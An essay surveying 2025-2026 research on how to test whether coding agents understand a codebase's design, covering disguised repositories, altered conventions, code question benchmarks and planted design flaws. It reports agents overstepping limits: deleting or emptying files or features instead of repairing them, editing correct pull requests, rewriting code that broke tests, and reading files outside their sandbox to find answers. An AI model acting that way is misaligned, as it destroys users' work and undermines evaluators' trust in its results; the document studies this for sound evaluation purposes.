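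In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original repository and 217 to arrive at the same patch in a disguised version. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django creates a method for displaying the chosen label, with a name of the form `get_FOO_display`. The bug was that Django overwrote a programmer's own method of that name. In the original repository, the agent searched the folder `django/db/models` for that pattern and immediately found the responsible file. In the disguised version, the folder was `storage_engine/object_models` and the method's name had the form `render_FOO_label`. There, the agent listed directories, searched the source and test files, and built a small reproduction of the bug.

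Chen and colleagues also disguised three repositories from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, again mostly because of the renaming. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but the model took 43 percent more actions. An agent seems able to recover most of the lost score by exploring more.

### Names carry meaning for people too

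A person who has never seen Django can guess something about a class from the name `QuerySet`. Renaming it `LedgerSuite` makes it less familiar to a model, but the new name is also misleading, since the class has nothing to do with ledgers. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from the misleading name rather than from the model being less able to use what it memorized, and human programmers might do worse for the same reason.

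*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 50 computer science undergraduates. Each student read 12 short Python or JavaScript functions and predicted what each would return for a given input. They got 40.46 percent right with the original variable names. Meaningless names lowered accuracy by 1.78 percentage points, and plausible but misleading names lowered it by 2.44. With about 120 answers for each version, these differences amount to two or three answers, well within chance. The effect on time was much larger, with students taking about 140 seconds on the original code and roughly a minute longer on every disguised version.

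The study probably understates how much names matter in a real project. The functions had fewer than 15 lines, so a patient reader could trace them by hand, which nobody can do with the whole of Django. Even the "original" versions also used `myFunct` in place of the function's own name, which is often the most informative name.

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same functions to seven small language models. The best, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8 percent with the original names, 64.2 percent with meaningless names and 51.8 percent with misleading ones. The next best scored 45.0, 44.0 and 34.2 percent, respectively. The more experienced students, by contrast, did better with misleading names than with the originals, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

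*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that shuffled or misleading names hurt older code models more than random strings did. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from a scrambled version and kept wrong but plausible names from it. A disguise therefore shouldn't use misleading names like those in *When Names Disappear* (2025), where a function that adds numbers up may be called `compute_max`. Such names can test whether a model checks a name against the code, but they measure familiarity poorly. To check that a disguise removes only familiarity, a tester could ask a programmer who doesn't know the project whether the new names are as helpful as the old ones.

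### Why the newer tasks matter

Disguising tasks that a model can't have memorised answers the objection more directly, because it separates the effect of lost familiarity from that of added difficulty. If the new names simply made code harder to understand, they should lower the success rate as much on fresh tasks as on old ones. But on the 110 newer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate stayed at 17.27 percent after the renaming.

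The equal success rates are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.4-mini solved about 19 of the 110 tasks, so losing the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer successes, and chance could easily hide a drop that small. The number of actions is more convincing. The full disguise raised it by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 percent on the newer tasks. Chen and colleagues add that the increase was larger in old and widely used repositories. Bad names may simply do more harm in large projects than in small ones, but most of GPT-5.4-mini's loss probably came from its familiarity with the original repositories. The researchers didn't run this control on the other three models.

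Relying on familiarity isn't a fault in itself. An engineer with ten years of Django experience would also be slower in a version with every name changed, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand Django. But the 35.6 percent is more useful than the 46.8 percent for predicting how an agent will do on a company's private code.

### Stronger models and rougher disguises

GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and the other three models in that experiment are small, cheap versions in their families. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) included Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison dates the first jump in coding agents to that model. The study ran four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, it compared 20 runs on the original code with 20 runs on differently disguised copies.

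Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. In the same harness, Opus 4.5 dropped 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. As with the smaller models, effort rose more consistently than failure. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0 to 22.9 percent more in every combination.

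These smaller losses don't show that stronger models depend less on familiar names, because the disguise left most names unchanged, including those of the project's classes, files and public functions. It replaced some local variable names with synonyms, swapped the branches of conditions and rewrote loops. It also planted unused code containing words from the issue, which a pure disguise shouldn't do. Opus 4.5 searched for one of those words and was sidetracked by the planted code, as a person might have been. Average losses were larger on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had found fewer signs that models had memorized Pro. If the disguise worked mainly by removing familiarity, one would expect larger losses on Verified.

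*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly the difference between disguising code and making it worse. It routed each import, the line by which one file uses another, through a chain of four intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, renamed the file that needed fixing, and placed near-copies of that file close by. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8 to 49.8 percent, and the number of files they opened per task rose from 4.77 to 13.24.

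All the programs still behaved as before, but any maintainer would call the new versions badly designed. Parnas's two indexing programs also behaved alike, though he expected one to be much harder to change. The drop is therefore better evidence of how agents cope with tangled code than of whether they had relied on memory. That is still worth knowing. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 had opened only one file in 53.8 percent of the tasks it solved in the original repositories, so success on SWE-bench Verified often takes very little knowledge of the wider codebase.

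Agents sometimes detect a disguise and undo it. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, an agent using MiniMax M2.5 saw in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced all the strange code, and reverted it before fixing the bug. That was sensible engineering, but it spoiled the experiment. A tester should therefore remove the history that records the disguise, or rewrite it to match the disguised code.

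### Changing a rule

A tester can't learn from a disguised repository whether an agent would follow an unusual design rule, because the disguise doesn't change the right answer. The tester has to alter the repository to find out.

Suppose a program imports bank records from a file. Each checking function returns an error as an ordinary value when a record is bad, and the main loop collects these errors so that one bad record doesn't stop the rest from being processed. Many Python programmers would instead raise an exception, which interrupts the work until other code catches it. The tester makes a copy in which every checking function raises an exception, and the loop catches each exception and ignores returned values. Both versions behave the same from the outside. In each version, the tester then asks the agent to make the program reject records dated in the future.

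A new check that raises an exception will halt the original repository's import at the first future date. If the check returns an error in the altered copy, the import will accept the bad record because no code reads the returned value. Hidden tests can detect either failure by importing a file with several bad records and checking the final report. An agent that succeeds in both versions has adapted to how each one handles errors, while an agent that succeeds only in the copy, which uses exceptions, has probably followed habit.

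The tester also has to find out what the agent's habit is, because a guess may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues did this by deleting all six existing endpoints from their task manager before asking for the new one. In one of their six pairs of equally valid solutions, the endpoint could either return a "not found" response directly or raise an exception for a central handler to turn into a response. All four agents returned the response directly in all 60 runs, so a tester who assumed that Python programmers prefer exceptions would have designed the test around the wrong habit. When the researchers restored the endpoints and made all of them raise exceptions, the agents raised exceptions in all 60 runs.

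The other five pairs gave almost the same result. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. The results are strong evidence that agents don't simply write whatever is most common on the internet, at least for small conventions that appear in every nearby file.

### Following a rule or copying a neighbour

An agent can follow a convention without knowing its purpose, by imitating the nearest similar file. Other conditions in Zhu and colleagues' study suggest that agents often did this. The new endpoint concerned tasks, so the researchers compared the effect of the three task endpoints with that of the three project endpoints. Agents adopted the less usual solution in 347 of 360 trials when only the task endpoints used it, compared with 13 of 360 when only the project endpoints did. Preferring the task files is reasonable, but the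 exact location of the examples also mattered in ways that are hard to justify. When two of the three task files returned identifiers as text, changing which two did so raised GPT-6 Sol's adoption of that convention from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. Sonnet 4.6 followed another convention in 11 of 15 runs when the single example was in the file that lists tasks, but ignored it when there were two examples in the files that create and update tasks.

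There is no design reason to prefer one of those arrangements over another. The listing file may have had more influence because it is the closest model for the new endpoint, which also reads tasks without changing them. Agents behaved similarly in four real open-source repositories, where the researchers rewrote the existing code to follow one convention or another. They matched the local style of error handling in all 945 working solutions that could be classified, and the local response format in 355 of 417.

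In the bank program, an agent could pass both versions by copying the neighboring check. A harder test would put the new check in a part of the program that has no checks yet, so that the only evidence of the rule is the loop that handles the results. The agent would then have to work out what the loop requires, which is closer to the problem in nanochat.

### Written instructions can spoil the test

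An altered repository must not contain documents that describe the old rule. At the start of a session, coding agents read an instruction file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a team records its conventions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the code used another. They covered 16 kinds of convention and, for each, also swapped the file's convention with the code's, so that a model's own preference couldn't decide the overall result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices.

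The agents hadn't necessarily misread the code, since Claude Code pointed out its conflict with the file in 79 of 80 runs and usually obeyed the file anyway. Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4 percent of their choices. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that agents followed written rules in 59 of 60 trials even though every endpoint did the opposite.

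A tester who changed the bank program but left one line about errors unchanged in its instruction file would therefore mostly measure whether the agent obeys that line. Outdated comments, README text and tests can cause the same problem. Testing whether an agent should obey a written rule that contradicts the code requires a separate experiment, in which the tester states which source is right.

### Swapped symbols and strange languages

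The most extreme alterations change the programming language itself. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules defining what each symbol does. The models had to work out the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that plus meant subtract and "less than" meant "greater than". Another replaced the usual symbols with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

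Swapping the meanings of symbols lowered scores far more than using an unfamiliar script. Under one of the two rule systems tested, GPT-5-mini scored 100 percent with ordinary symbols, 99 with the unfamiliar script and 79 with the swap. QwQ 32B, an open model, scored 98, 86 and 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected on these simple programs, scoring 99, 100 and 98. On long, randomly generated programs, however, it fell from 69 percent to 47 with the unfamiliar script and 39 with the swap.

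The model consults the rules when it meets an unknown symbol, but it seems to settle on an answer before consulting them when the symbol is familiar. This is a good reason to use altered repositories as well as disguised ones, because a model may handle new names well and still misread an old name that has a new meaning. A tester can apply the same idea to a library by swapping two of a function's arguments in a private copy, correcting every existing call, and checking whether the agent's new calls use the original order or the new one. However, the models tested were from 2025 and had no tools, whereas a coding agent could run the program and notice that the result was wrong.

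*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 short problems in rare languages invented largely as puzzles, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Top models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the rare languages. Those models could revise an answer at most five times, and the outcome changed completely when models had tools.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of the five languages, with files to work in and unlimited test runs. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 98.8 percent of the Brainfuck problems, up from its previous best of 6.2 percent, and 99.7 percent of the problems overall. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent overall.

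The agents often solved problems by avoiding writing the unfamiliar language directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed. When the researchers forbade such generators, Opus 4.6 dropped from solving 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. So the agents did depend on a familiar language, but they used it to solve an unfamiliar problem, as a good engineer might. Knowing this strategy wasn't enough for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of it, and 64 when given working helper code.

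These problems are small and self-contained, with no existing design to respect, so they test how well an agent learns an unfamiliar tool, not whether it understands design intent. They still separate agents that score similarly on familiar code. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, close to Opus 4.6's 79.6, but solved only 11.3 percent of the problems in rare languages.

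## Asking the model what the code is for and why it is built that way

Peter Naur held that someone who has the theory of a program can answer questions about it, so one way to test a model is to ask it about the code. An agent that adds a check in the local style may understand why the program handles errors that way, or it may have copied the nearest file. Its explanation could help show which. But a model can also use general knowledge of software to explain a repository it has never read, and most of the difficulty in designing such a test is detecting when it has done so.

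### Where the questions come from

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorted developers' questions from 77,100 GitHub issues into four types: what, why, where and how. The team turned the questions into templates, a language model filled these in with details from 15 Python repositories, and people selected and refined 720 of the results. One question asks why a component that generates spline functions uses an identity matrix of coefficients. A language model helped draft a reference answer to each question from retrieved code, and two developers worked on each answer independently. A grader compares the tested model's answer with the reference answer.

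Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoProbe*, instead used questions that people had asked in GitHub Discussions, the forums attached to many repositories. Each reference answer is the reply that the asker or a maintainer marked as the answer. Yang and colleagues avoided bug reports because these often contain an error message that leads straight to the right file. Automatic filters reduced 5,233 threads to 1,107 candidates. Annotators then discarded more than half of those, mostly because someone could answer them without understanding the repository. The final benchmark has 500 questions about 50 repositories in 15 programming languages.

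One drawback of real questions is that their answers are public. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) describes models that repeated accepted answers from the help site Stack Overflow almost word for word. One used the distinctive phrase "Stateful Behaviour" from an answer about WireMock, a testing tool. Yang and colleagues used only repositories created since the start of 2024, but some of the models they tested came out in 2026 and could have trained on many of the discussions.

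### Grading an explanation

An explanation can't be tested by running it, so benchmarks usually have a language model grade it. In SWE-QA, the grader gives up to 20 points for each of five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. In RepoProbe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns each reference answer into a checklist of one to four facts worth nine points in total, plus one point for clarity. The same model later grades the answers, and it must write its reasons for each item before choosing from a fixed set of scores.

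Yang and colleagues compared overall ratings with a checklist by grading three models' answers five times with each method. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 8.3 percentage points under overall ratings and by 3.2 under the checklist. One of its answers received 50 percent in one run and 90 in another, because the grader first decided that an additional claim contradicted the reference and then that it helpfully elaborated on it. The checklist makes grading more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. The accepted reply in a forum is one that helped one person, and a model that offers a different valid solution may lose most of the points.

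The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 62.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 62.1 percent. Opus 4.6 gave perfect answers most often, 27.5 percent of the time. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones probably do better. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7 percent of the points for clarity but only 60.3 percent for facts, so a well-organised explanation isn't good evidence that the model has read the code properly.

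Yang and colleagues had another model classify the low-scoring answers of three leading models by what went wrong. On average, 32.7 percent of these failures came from finding the right code but misreading it, 28.2 percent from vague or incomplete explanations, and 18.9 percent from missing the relevant files. Only 3.7 percent referred to things that didn't exist, while 15.8 percent showed what the researchers call edit bias, proposing new code instead of working out how the existing system behaves.

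Their main example of edit bias comes from adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents. A user asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs. The underlying problem was that the program crashed when Windows wouldn't let it create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. GPT-5.2 explained at length how to add the setting, which wouldn't have fixed the crash. The maintainer fixed it by copying the file instead of linking to it. "Edit bias" seems the wrong name for this, since the maintainer's fix was also an edit. GPT-5.2 failed because it answered the literal request without finding the cause.

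### How much the model knew already

In the prior-only control on SWE-QA, GPT-5.1 answered the questions without any code and scored 61.41 out of 100, compared with 70.79 in OpenHands, a harness that let it explore the repository. The difference is small partly because the grading also rewards clarity and relevance, which a model can achieve without reading the code. On correctness and completeness alone, its score rose from 42 percent of the available points without the code to 60 percent in OpenHands. Even on these criteria, it earned more than two-thirds as many points from the question alone. Yang and colleagues gave every model the repository, so their results don't show how much of GPT-5.2's 62.7 percent came from reading it.

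The control matters most for questions about design rationale. With OpenHands, the six models Peng and colleagues tested scored highest on these questions, averaging 71.48, and lowest on questions about architecture, averaging 61.84. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because design reasons are often written down in comments and documentation, but the reasons may also be easy to guess.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. An agent explores the code, writes an answer citing at least three pieces of evidence from specific files and functions, and only then derives a question from that answer. Four models answered 528 such questions about ten well-known Python projects, given either no repository, a copy stripped of comments and documentation, or the full repository. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

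| Question type | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.484 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Why | 0.536 | 0.837 | 0.840 |
| Where | 0.479 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| How | 0.500 | 0.869 | 0.876 |

"Why" questions had the highest scores without the repository and the lowest with it, so reading the code helped least on the questions that matter most for testing design intent. The documentation made almost no difference, but Zhang and colleagues had removed from the reference answers claims that only the documentation could support. On another 100 questions written from the documentation, the models averaged 0.629 without the repository. The projects are famous, so these scores combine general knowledge with memory of the particular project. Language models wrote and graded everything, with no human check.

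### Build-and-Find

*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) used repositories newly written by agents, so that answers could not come from memory of the particular project. A builder agent wrote a program from a specification that listed the intended behaviour and design choices. A finder agent then received the program and a set of questions, but not the specification, and had to recover those choices. There were two specifications, one for a small database and one for a web framework, each with 15 four-option multiple-choice questions.

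Six models were each tested at high and low reasoning effort, giving 12 configurations. Each configuration built every program twice, producing 48 repositories, of which 41 compiled as required. All 12 configurations then acted as finders and examined each of the 41 repositories three times, giving 1,476 runs and 22,140 answers.

The finders chose the specified option 96.7 percent of the time. The same configurations chose it 97.2 percent of the time in a control where they saw only the questions. After matching the runs, Lin estimated the effect of having the repository at −0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.2 to +2.6. The questions were meant to test whether the finders could recover a design from code, but general engineering knowledge was enough to answer them. Without the control, the 96.7 percent score would have suggested that the models understood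 these repositories almost perfectly.

One question, about how the web framework composes its middleware, shows how this happened. Middleware is the code that each request passes through before it reaches the page, such as a logger or a login check. In the specified design, all middleware share one interface and run in the order the site registered them. One of the wrong options would have made the framework re-export another library's types, and another involved a macro that generated different code for each route. The specified design is sensible and ordinary, so a competent programmer would pick it without reading any of the code.

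Lin then put eight of the questions to two models without the options. They answered 38 of 48 correctly with a repository and 13 of 48 without one. With the options, they had answered the same questions correctly every time in both conditions. On the middleware question, all six free-text answers were right with the code and none without it. So the options had revealed a lot about the answers. Removing them may not be enough, because the models still answered correctly about a quarter of the time from general knowledge, and Lin had chosen the eight questions from those that models found hardest without the repository. The check was also small, with one repository for each program, and Lin graded all the answers alone.

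Lin later rechecked the source code and found 195 combinations of repository and question where the code didn't clearly implement the specified choice. The finders had still selected that choice in 97.3 percent of their answers. This is worrying, but it doesn't establish that they ignored the code. In 190 of the 195 cases, the choice was absent or ambiguous rather than clearly replaced by another, so the specified option may still have been the closest. Lin had also originally counted nearly all of these cases as implemented because two of the finders consistently chose the specified option, which made a high rate almost inevitable.

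Because accuracy was so high, Lin compared the repositories by how much finders had to read. Lin counted the bytes in the new text that a finder's tools returned and in its search and reading commands, using only runs in which the finder got every scored question right. For each finder and program, Lin divided the average for one builder's repositories by the lowest average for any builder, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. A score of 1 means a builder's repositories needed the least reading for every finder and program. Among the high-effort builders, GPT-5.5 scored 1.03, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.51, and MiMo 2.5 Pro came last with 1.98.

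Lin takes lower effort as a sign that a design is easier to find. I think the control undermines this too. If finders could answer without reading, the number of bytes they read reflects how much they chose to look at and how long the files were. The Claude models tended to write longer README files and more comments, which add to the bytes a finder reads even when they help. The measure would be more informative if finders couldn't answer the questions until they had found the relevant code.

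### Questions that general knowledge gets wrong

Keeping only the hardest multiple-choice questions doesn't solve the problem, because the control still scored 91.8 percent on the ten that models had answered least consistently without a repository. Lin recommends that future tests vary the specified design among equally plausible alternatives, so that the right answer isn't always the most common one.

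"How is the middleware stack composed?" is a weak question because the usual answer is right. A better version is: "A site registers a logger first and a login check second. The login check rejects a visitor. Does the logger record the visit, and which line decides this?" The tester asks this about two copies of the framework. In one, middleware run in the order of registration, so the logger records the request before the login check rejects it. In the other, they run in reverse order, so the rejected request never reaches the logger. Both designs are reasonable, but a model that relies on habit will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

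The tester should give credit only when a model answers correctly for both copies in a pair. Under this rule, a model that always answers yes scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right.

Asking the model to cite the line of code that supports its answer makes guessing even less useful, but only if that line rules out the alternative. Both copies contain a list of middleware and a function for registering them, so citing either of those doesn't rule it out. The decisive line sets the direction in which the program goes through the list. The tester changed that line to make the second copy, so they can easily check the citation.

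A looser requirement would accept too many wrong or poorly supported answers. In Lin's free-text check, all 48 answers given with a repository cited files that contained the relevant code, including the ten wrong answers. In a separate audit of 72 correct multiple-choice answers, Lin judged that the cited evidence fully supported 65. But 23 of those 65 concerned design choices that the later audit found the code didn't clearly implement, which suggests that even a person checking citations can accept a plausible one too readily.

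Code shows what a program does but often not why, so evaluators also need to check answers about reasons against the project's records. Suppose a payment program gives up after three attempts. A model asked why will probably say that this avoids overloading the server. If a note in the project's history explains that the payment provider locks an account after the fourth attempt, the question has a specific answer that the model is unlikely to guess from general knowledge. If there is no such note, the model's answer should count as correct if it says that the repository doesn't give a reason.

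Before using a question, the tester should put it to several models more than once without the repository, and rewrite it if they answer correctly. The final control should use fresh runs, because models may have missed an easy question by chance during screening. It should also take place in a sealed environment. In 11 of Lin's 72 control runs, agents read files outside their own folder, and in three of those they opened files containing answers. Lin excluded all 11 runs from the 97.2 percent figure.

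### When the documents are wrong

A model can also cite a line that exists in a document but is wrong about the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, measured how often this might happen with context files, their name for instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. They collected 3,602 of these files from 3,346 open-source projects and checked two kinds of statement about architecture.

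One kind of statement gives the location of something, for example that the code for handling requests is in a certain folder. Of 41,090 such statements, 5.3 percent named a path that the researchers' program couldn't find. Many of these were examples or placeholders, and after reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that only 2.2 percent were real errors. The rate for README files was similar, at 3.5 percent.

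Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less reliable. Of the 184 rules the researchers could check, 33, or 18 percent, were already broken when they were written. The true share is probably higher, since the checking program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules it reported as intact. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Nearly all the broken rules stayed broken for the rest of the study, although the researchers typically followed a file for only about two months.

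Many of these rules describe a goal that the code doesn't yet meet. In one project's file, the team tells agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components that the team is removing. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study. A model needs both the rule and the code, because with only the rule it would say that the project doesn't use MUI, and with only the code it might recommend MUI for the next screen.

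A tester should check every documented rule against the code before using it in a reference answer, and ask separately what the program does now and what the team wants new code to do. If the code conflicts with a rule, only a maintainer can say whether the rule is a goal or out of date. Repeating the questions on a copy without documentation, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows which answers depend on the documents. Maintainers can make both the test and the agent's ordinary work easier by marking which rules are goals and listing known exceptions. Ghimire and Damian also recommend enforcing important rules with a linter, a program that checks code automatically.

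### Explaining a rule and following it

A correct explanation that cites the right line doesn't show that the model will act on it. Lin treats recovering a design and changing the code safely as separate abilities, and Build-and-Find measures only design recovery. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code nearly always pointed out that the instruction file contradicted the code, but it usually obeyed the file anyway. That may have been a reasonable reading of its instructions, but the agent would have earned nearly full marks on a test that only checked whether it had noticed the code's convention.

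An agent could likewise explain the order of the middleware correctly and then, when asked to log every failed login, register the logger where rejected requests never reach it. The tester therefore has to set the logging task too, in a new session, because answering a question about the order reminds the agent to think about it.

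## Evaluating design suggestions before they are built

Before anyone writes the code, a programmer may ask an agent whether to split a module in two or where a new feature belongs. The answer could be a refactoring (a change to the structure of code that keeps its behaviour), a boundary between modules, an architecture decision such as the choice of database, or a comment on a colleague's pull request. Such advice can't be run, so tests can't check it. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) says that architecture "lacks a single executable oracle", meaning a program that can decide whether an answer is right.

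A design question may also have several good answers. Zhou and Li (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 real architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub and compared five models' reasons for the decisions with those of human experts. The models reproduced 63 to 72 percent of the experts' reasons, but only about 27 percent of what the models wrote matched a reason from an expert. Some of the rest was presumably padding, and some may have been good arguments that the expert didn't write down, but the score treats both as errors. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks have the same problem, because a single reference solution penalises equally valid alternatives.

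An exam such as *SAKE* (2026), which has 2,154 multiple-choice questions drawn from two standard books on software design, avoids this problem. But a model could answer every question correctly and still misjudge whether a particular codebase needs any of the patterns in those books. The paper also cites a review in which about a third of studies of language models in software architecture didn't compare their results with any baseline. Without a baseline, a tester can't tell good advice about a codebase from advice that would suit any codebase.

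### Comparing suggestions with what the maintainers did later

One source of comparison is the project's own future:

1. Take the repository as it stood on a date after the model's training cutoff, and remove all later history and internet access.
2. Ask for a short ranked list of design changes. Put the same request to the model with only a description of the project, as a prior-only control.
3. List the design changes that the maintainers made over the following year, with their reasons.
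4. Have somebody who doesn't know where each suggestion came from decide which ones match, judging by the problem and the remedy and ignoring details such as names.

A person should do the third step. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) found that when models described design decisions, they often focused too much on implementation and left out the reason for the change.

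*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment of this kind. It used 100 large refactorings from 87 open-source repositories, with a median of 73 files edited, and removed the commit history. The agent received either a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long, or only an area to improve, in about 38 characters. Automatic rules then checked whether the agent had removed and introduced the same patterns as the human developers. In one project, for example, the developers replaced a central function for reading stored settings with a separate function for each kind of data, and the rules accept any reasonable names for the new functions. A filter discarded rules that enforced an arbitrary choice.

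When agents were given detailed instructions, the best one scored 69.6 percent. When they were told only which area to refactor, the best score was 7.9 percent, by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 reached 20.6 percent when it first proposed several plans and a judge who knew the human solution picked the plan closest to it. The agents could therefore carry out most of these refactorings but rarely chose them on their own.

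They did not necessarily choose badly. Thirty-eight characters leave room for many improvements, and nobody measured how often a second group of experienced developers would have picked the same one. The human commits are also messy, scoring only 48.5 percent on a measure of how well a change keeps to the intended refactoring, according to the project page for LogicStar's *CodeTaste*. A tester should show the unmatched suggestions to a maintainer before counting them as wrong, because the team may have lacked time for a good idea or never thought of it.

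A match can also mislead. The commits in *CodeTaste* date from 2025 or earlier, so models may have trained on them. *An Empirical Study on the Code Refactoring Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that such a comparison can't reflect a model's real ability. Because the scores were low, memorization matters less for this result than it would for a high score from a newer model. Using only recent commits creates a different problem. The maintainers may have asked a model for advice, so a model that matches their commit may only be repeating what an earlier model suggested. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) examined 190 cases in which developers had consulted ChatGPT about refactoring, and found that they often changed its suggestions before committing them.

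### Planting a flaw

The tester can avoid relying on history by putting a known flaw into the code:

1. Ask a maintainer for a design rule and check that the existing code obeys it, since some of the written rules that Ghimire and Damian checked were broken from the start.
2. Write a small, plausible change that breaks the rule and still passes the tests. Drop it if an ordinary code checker finds the flaw.
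3. Write similar changes that contain no flaw.
4. Ask the model to review each change several times, without telling it whether to expect a problem.
5. Count a detection only if the review identifies the planted flaw. Have a maintainer sort the other objections into real problems and false alarms.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) did roughly this with 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Twenty-five contained 31 planted flaws in total, and five were correct. Claude Code had to review each pull request against the project's conventions and fix whatever was wrong, five times with each of three models. Nine free code checkers, run without project-specific rules, together caught only 8 of the 31 flaws, so most of the flaws did depend on the project.

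When the flaw was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the models fixed it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the flaw broke an architecture rule, for example because a data module imported code from the web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed it in 5 of 45 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 19 and Fable 5.1 in 13. When a commercial checker showed them which rule the code broke and where, they fixed it in 35, 41 and 45 runs respectively. The models therefore had more trouble discovering the rule than fixing the code.

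Wynter's company sells that checker, which detected all 31 flaws, so the selection of flaws probably favours it. The results for agents working alone are more trustworthy, though they may understate how often the agents detected flaws. In 24 of its 45 runs on architecture rules, Fable removed the flaw by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, which Wynter rightly didn't count as a repair. Fable may have recognised the broken rule in those runs, or it may have removed the file for another reason. Asking for written advice could show which.

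The most worrying result was that all three models usually changed pull requests that were already correct. Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25, and Fable in 20. In the other five, Fable removed the new feature. If a reviewer finds fault with every change, a tester can't treat its objection to a flawed change as evidence that it recognized the flaw.

Agents are no more restrained when users explicitly ask for improvements. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave five models 60 small, clean Java programs and had a simulated user ask for more refactoring ten times in a row. The models left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Automatic quality measures improved mostly on the first turn, so the first edit was often justified, but the models still changed the code in at least 83 percent of the later turns. In one set of programs, Claude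 Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7 percent of the turns in which it said no change was needed. The extra edits split code up far more often than they merged it. On the same programs, GPT-5.5 split off new functions or classes an average of 22.6 times per program and merged one back 0.1 times.

A user who asks for design suggestions ten times clearly wants a change, and many human contractors would propose one. The tester should therefore tell the model that "no change" is an acceptable answer, and count how often it gives that answer.

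The choice of flaw also affects what a test measures. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to put textbook design faults into seven popular Python projects. It kept a case only if the tests still passed, and used the original human code as the reference. The best combination of agent and model scored 50 out of 100 for removing the fault, while the same judge gave the original code 97. This procedure produces 294 cases with little effort, but it mostly tests general skill, because the agents knew the type of fault and the files involved, and a textbook fault is wrong in almost any project. Unwritten rules are harder for models. Wynter reports that an earlier study of recorded architecture decisions found that models detected violations well when the decision was explicit and could be inferred from the code, and less well when it was implicit.

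### What AI reviewers find in real pull requests

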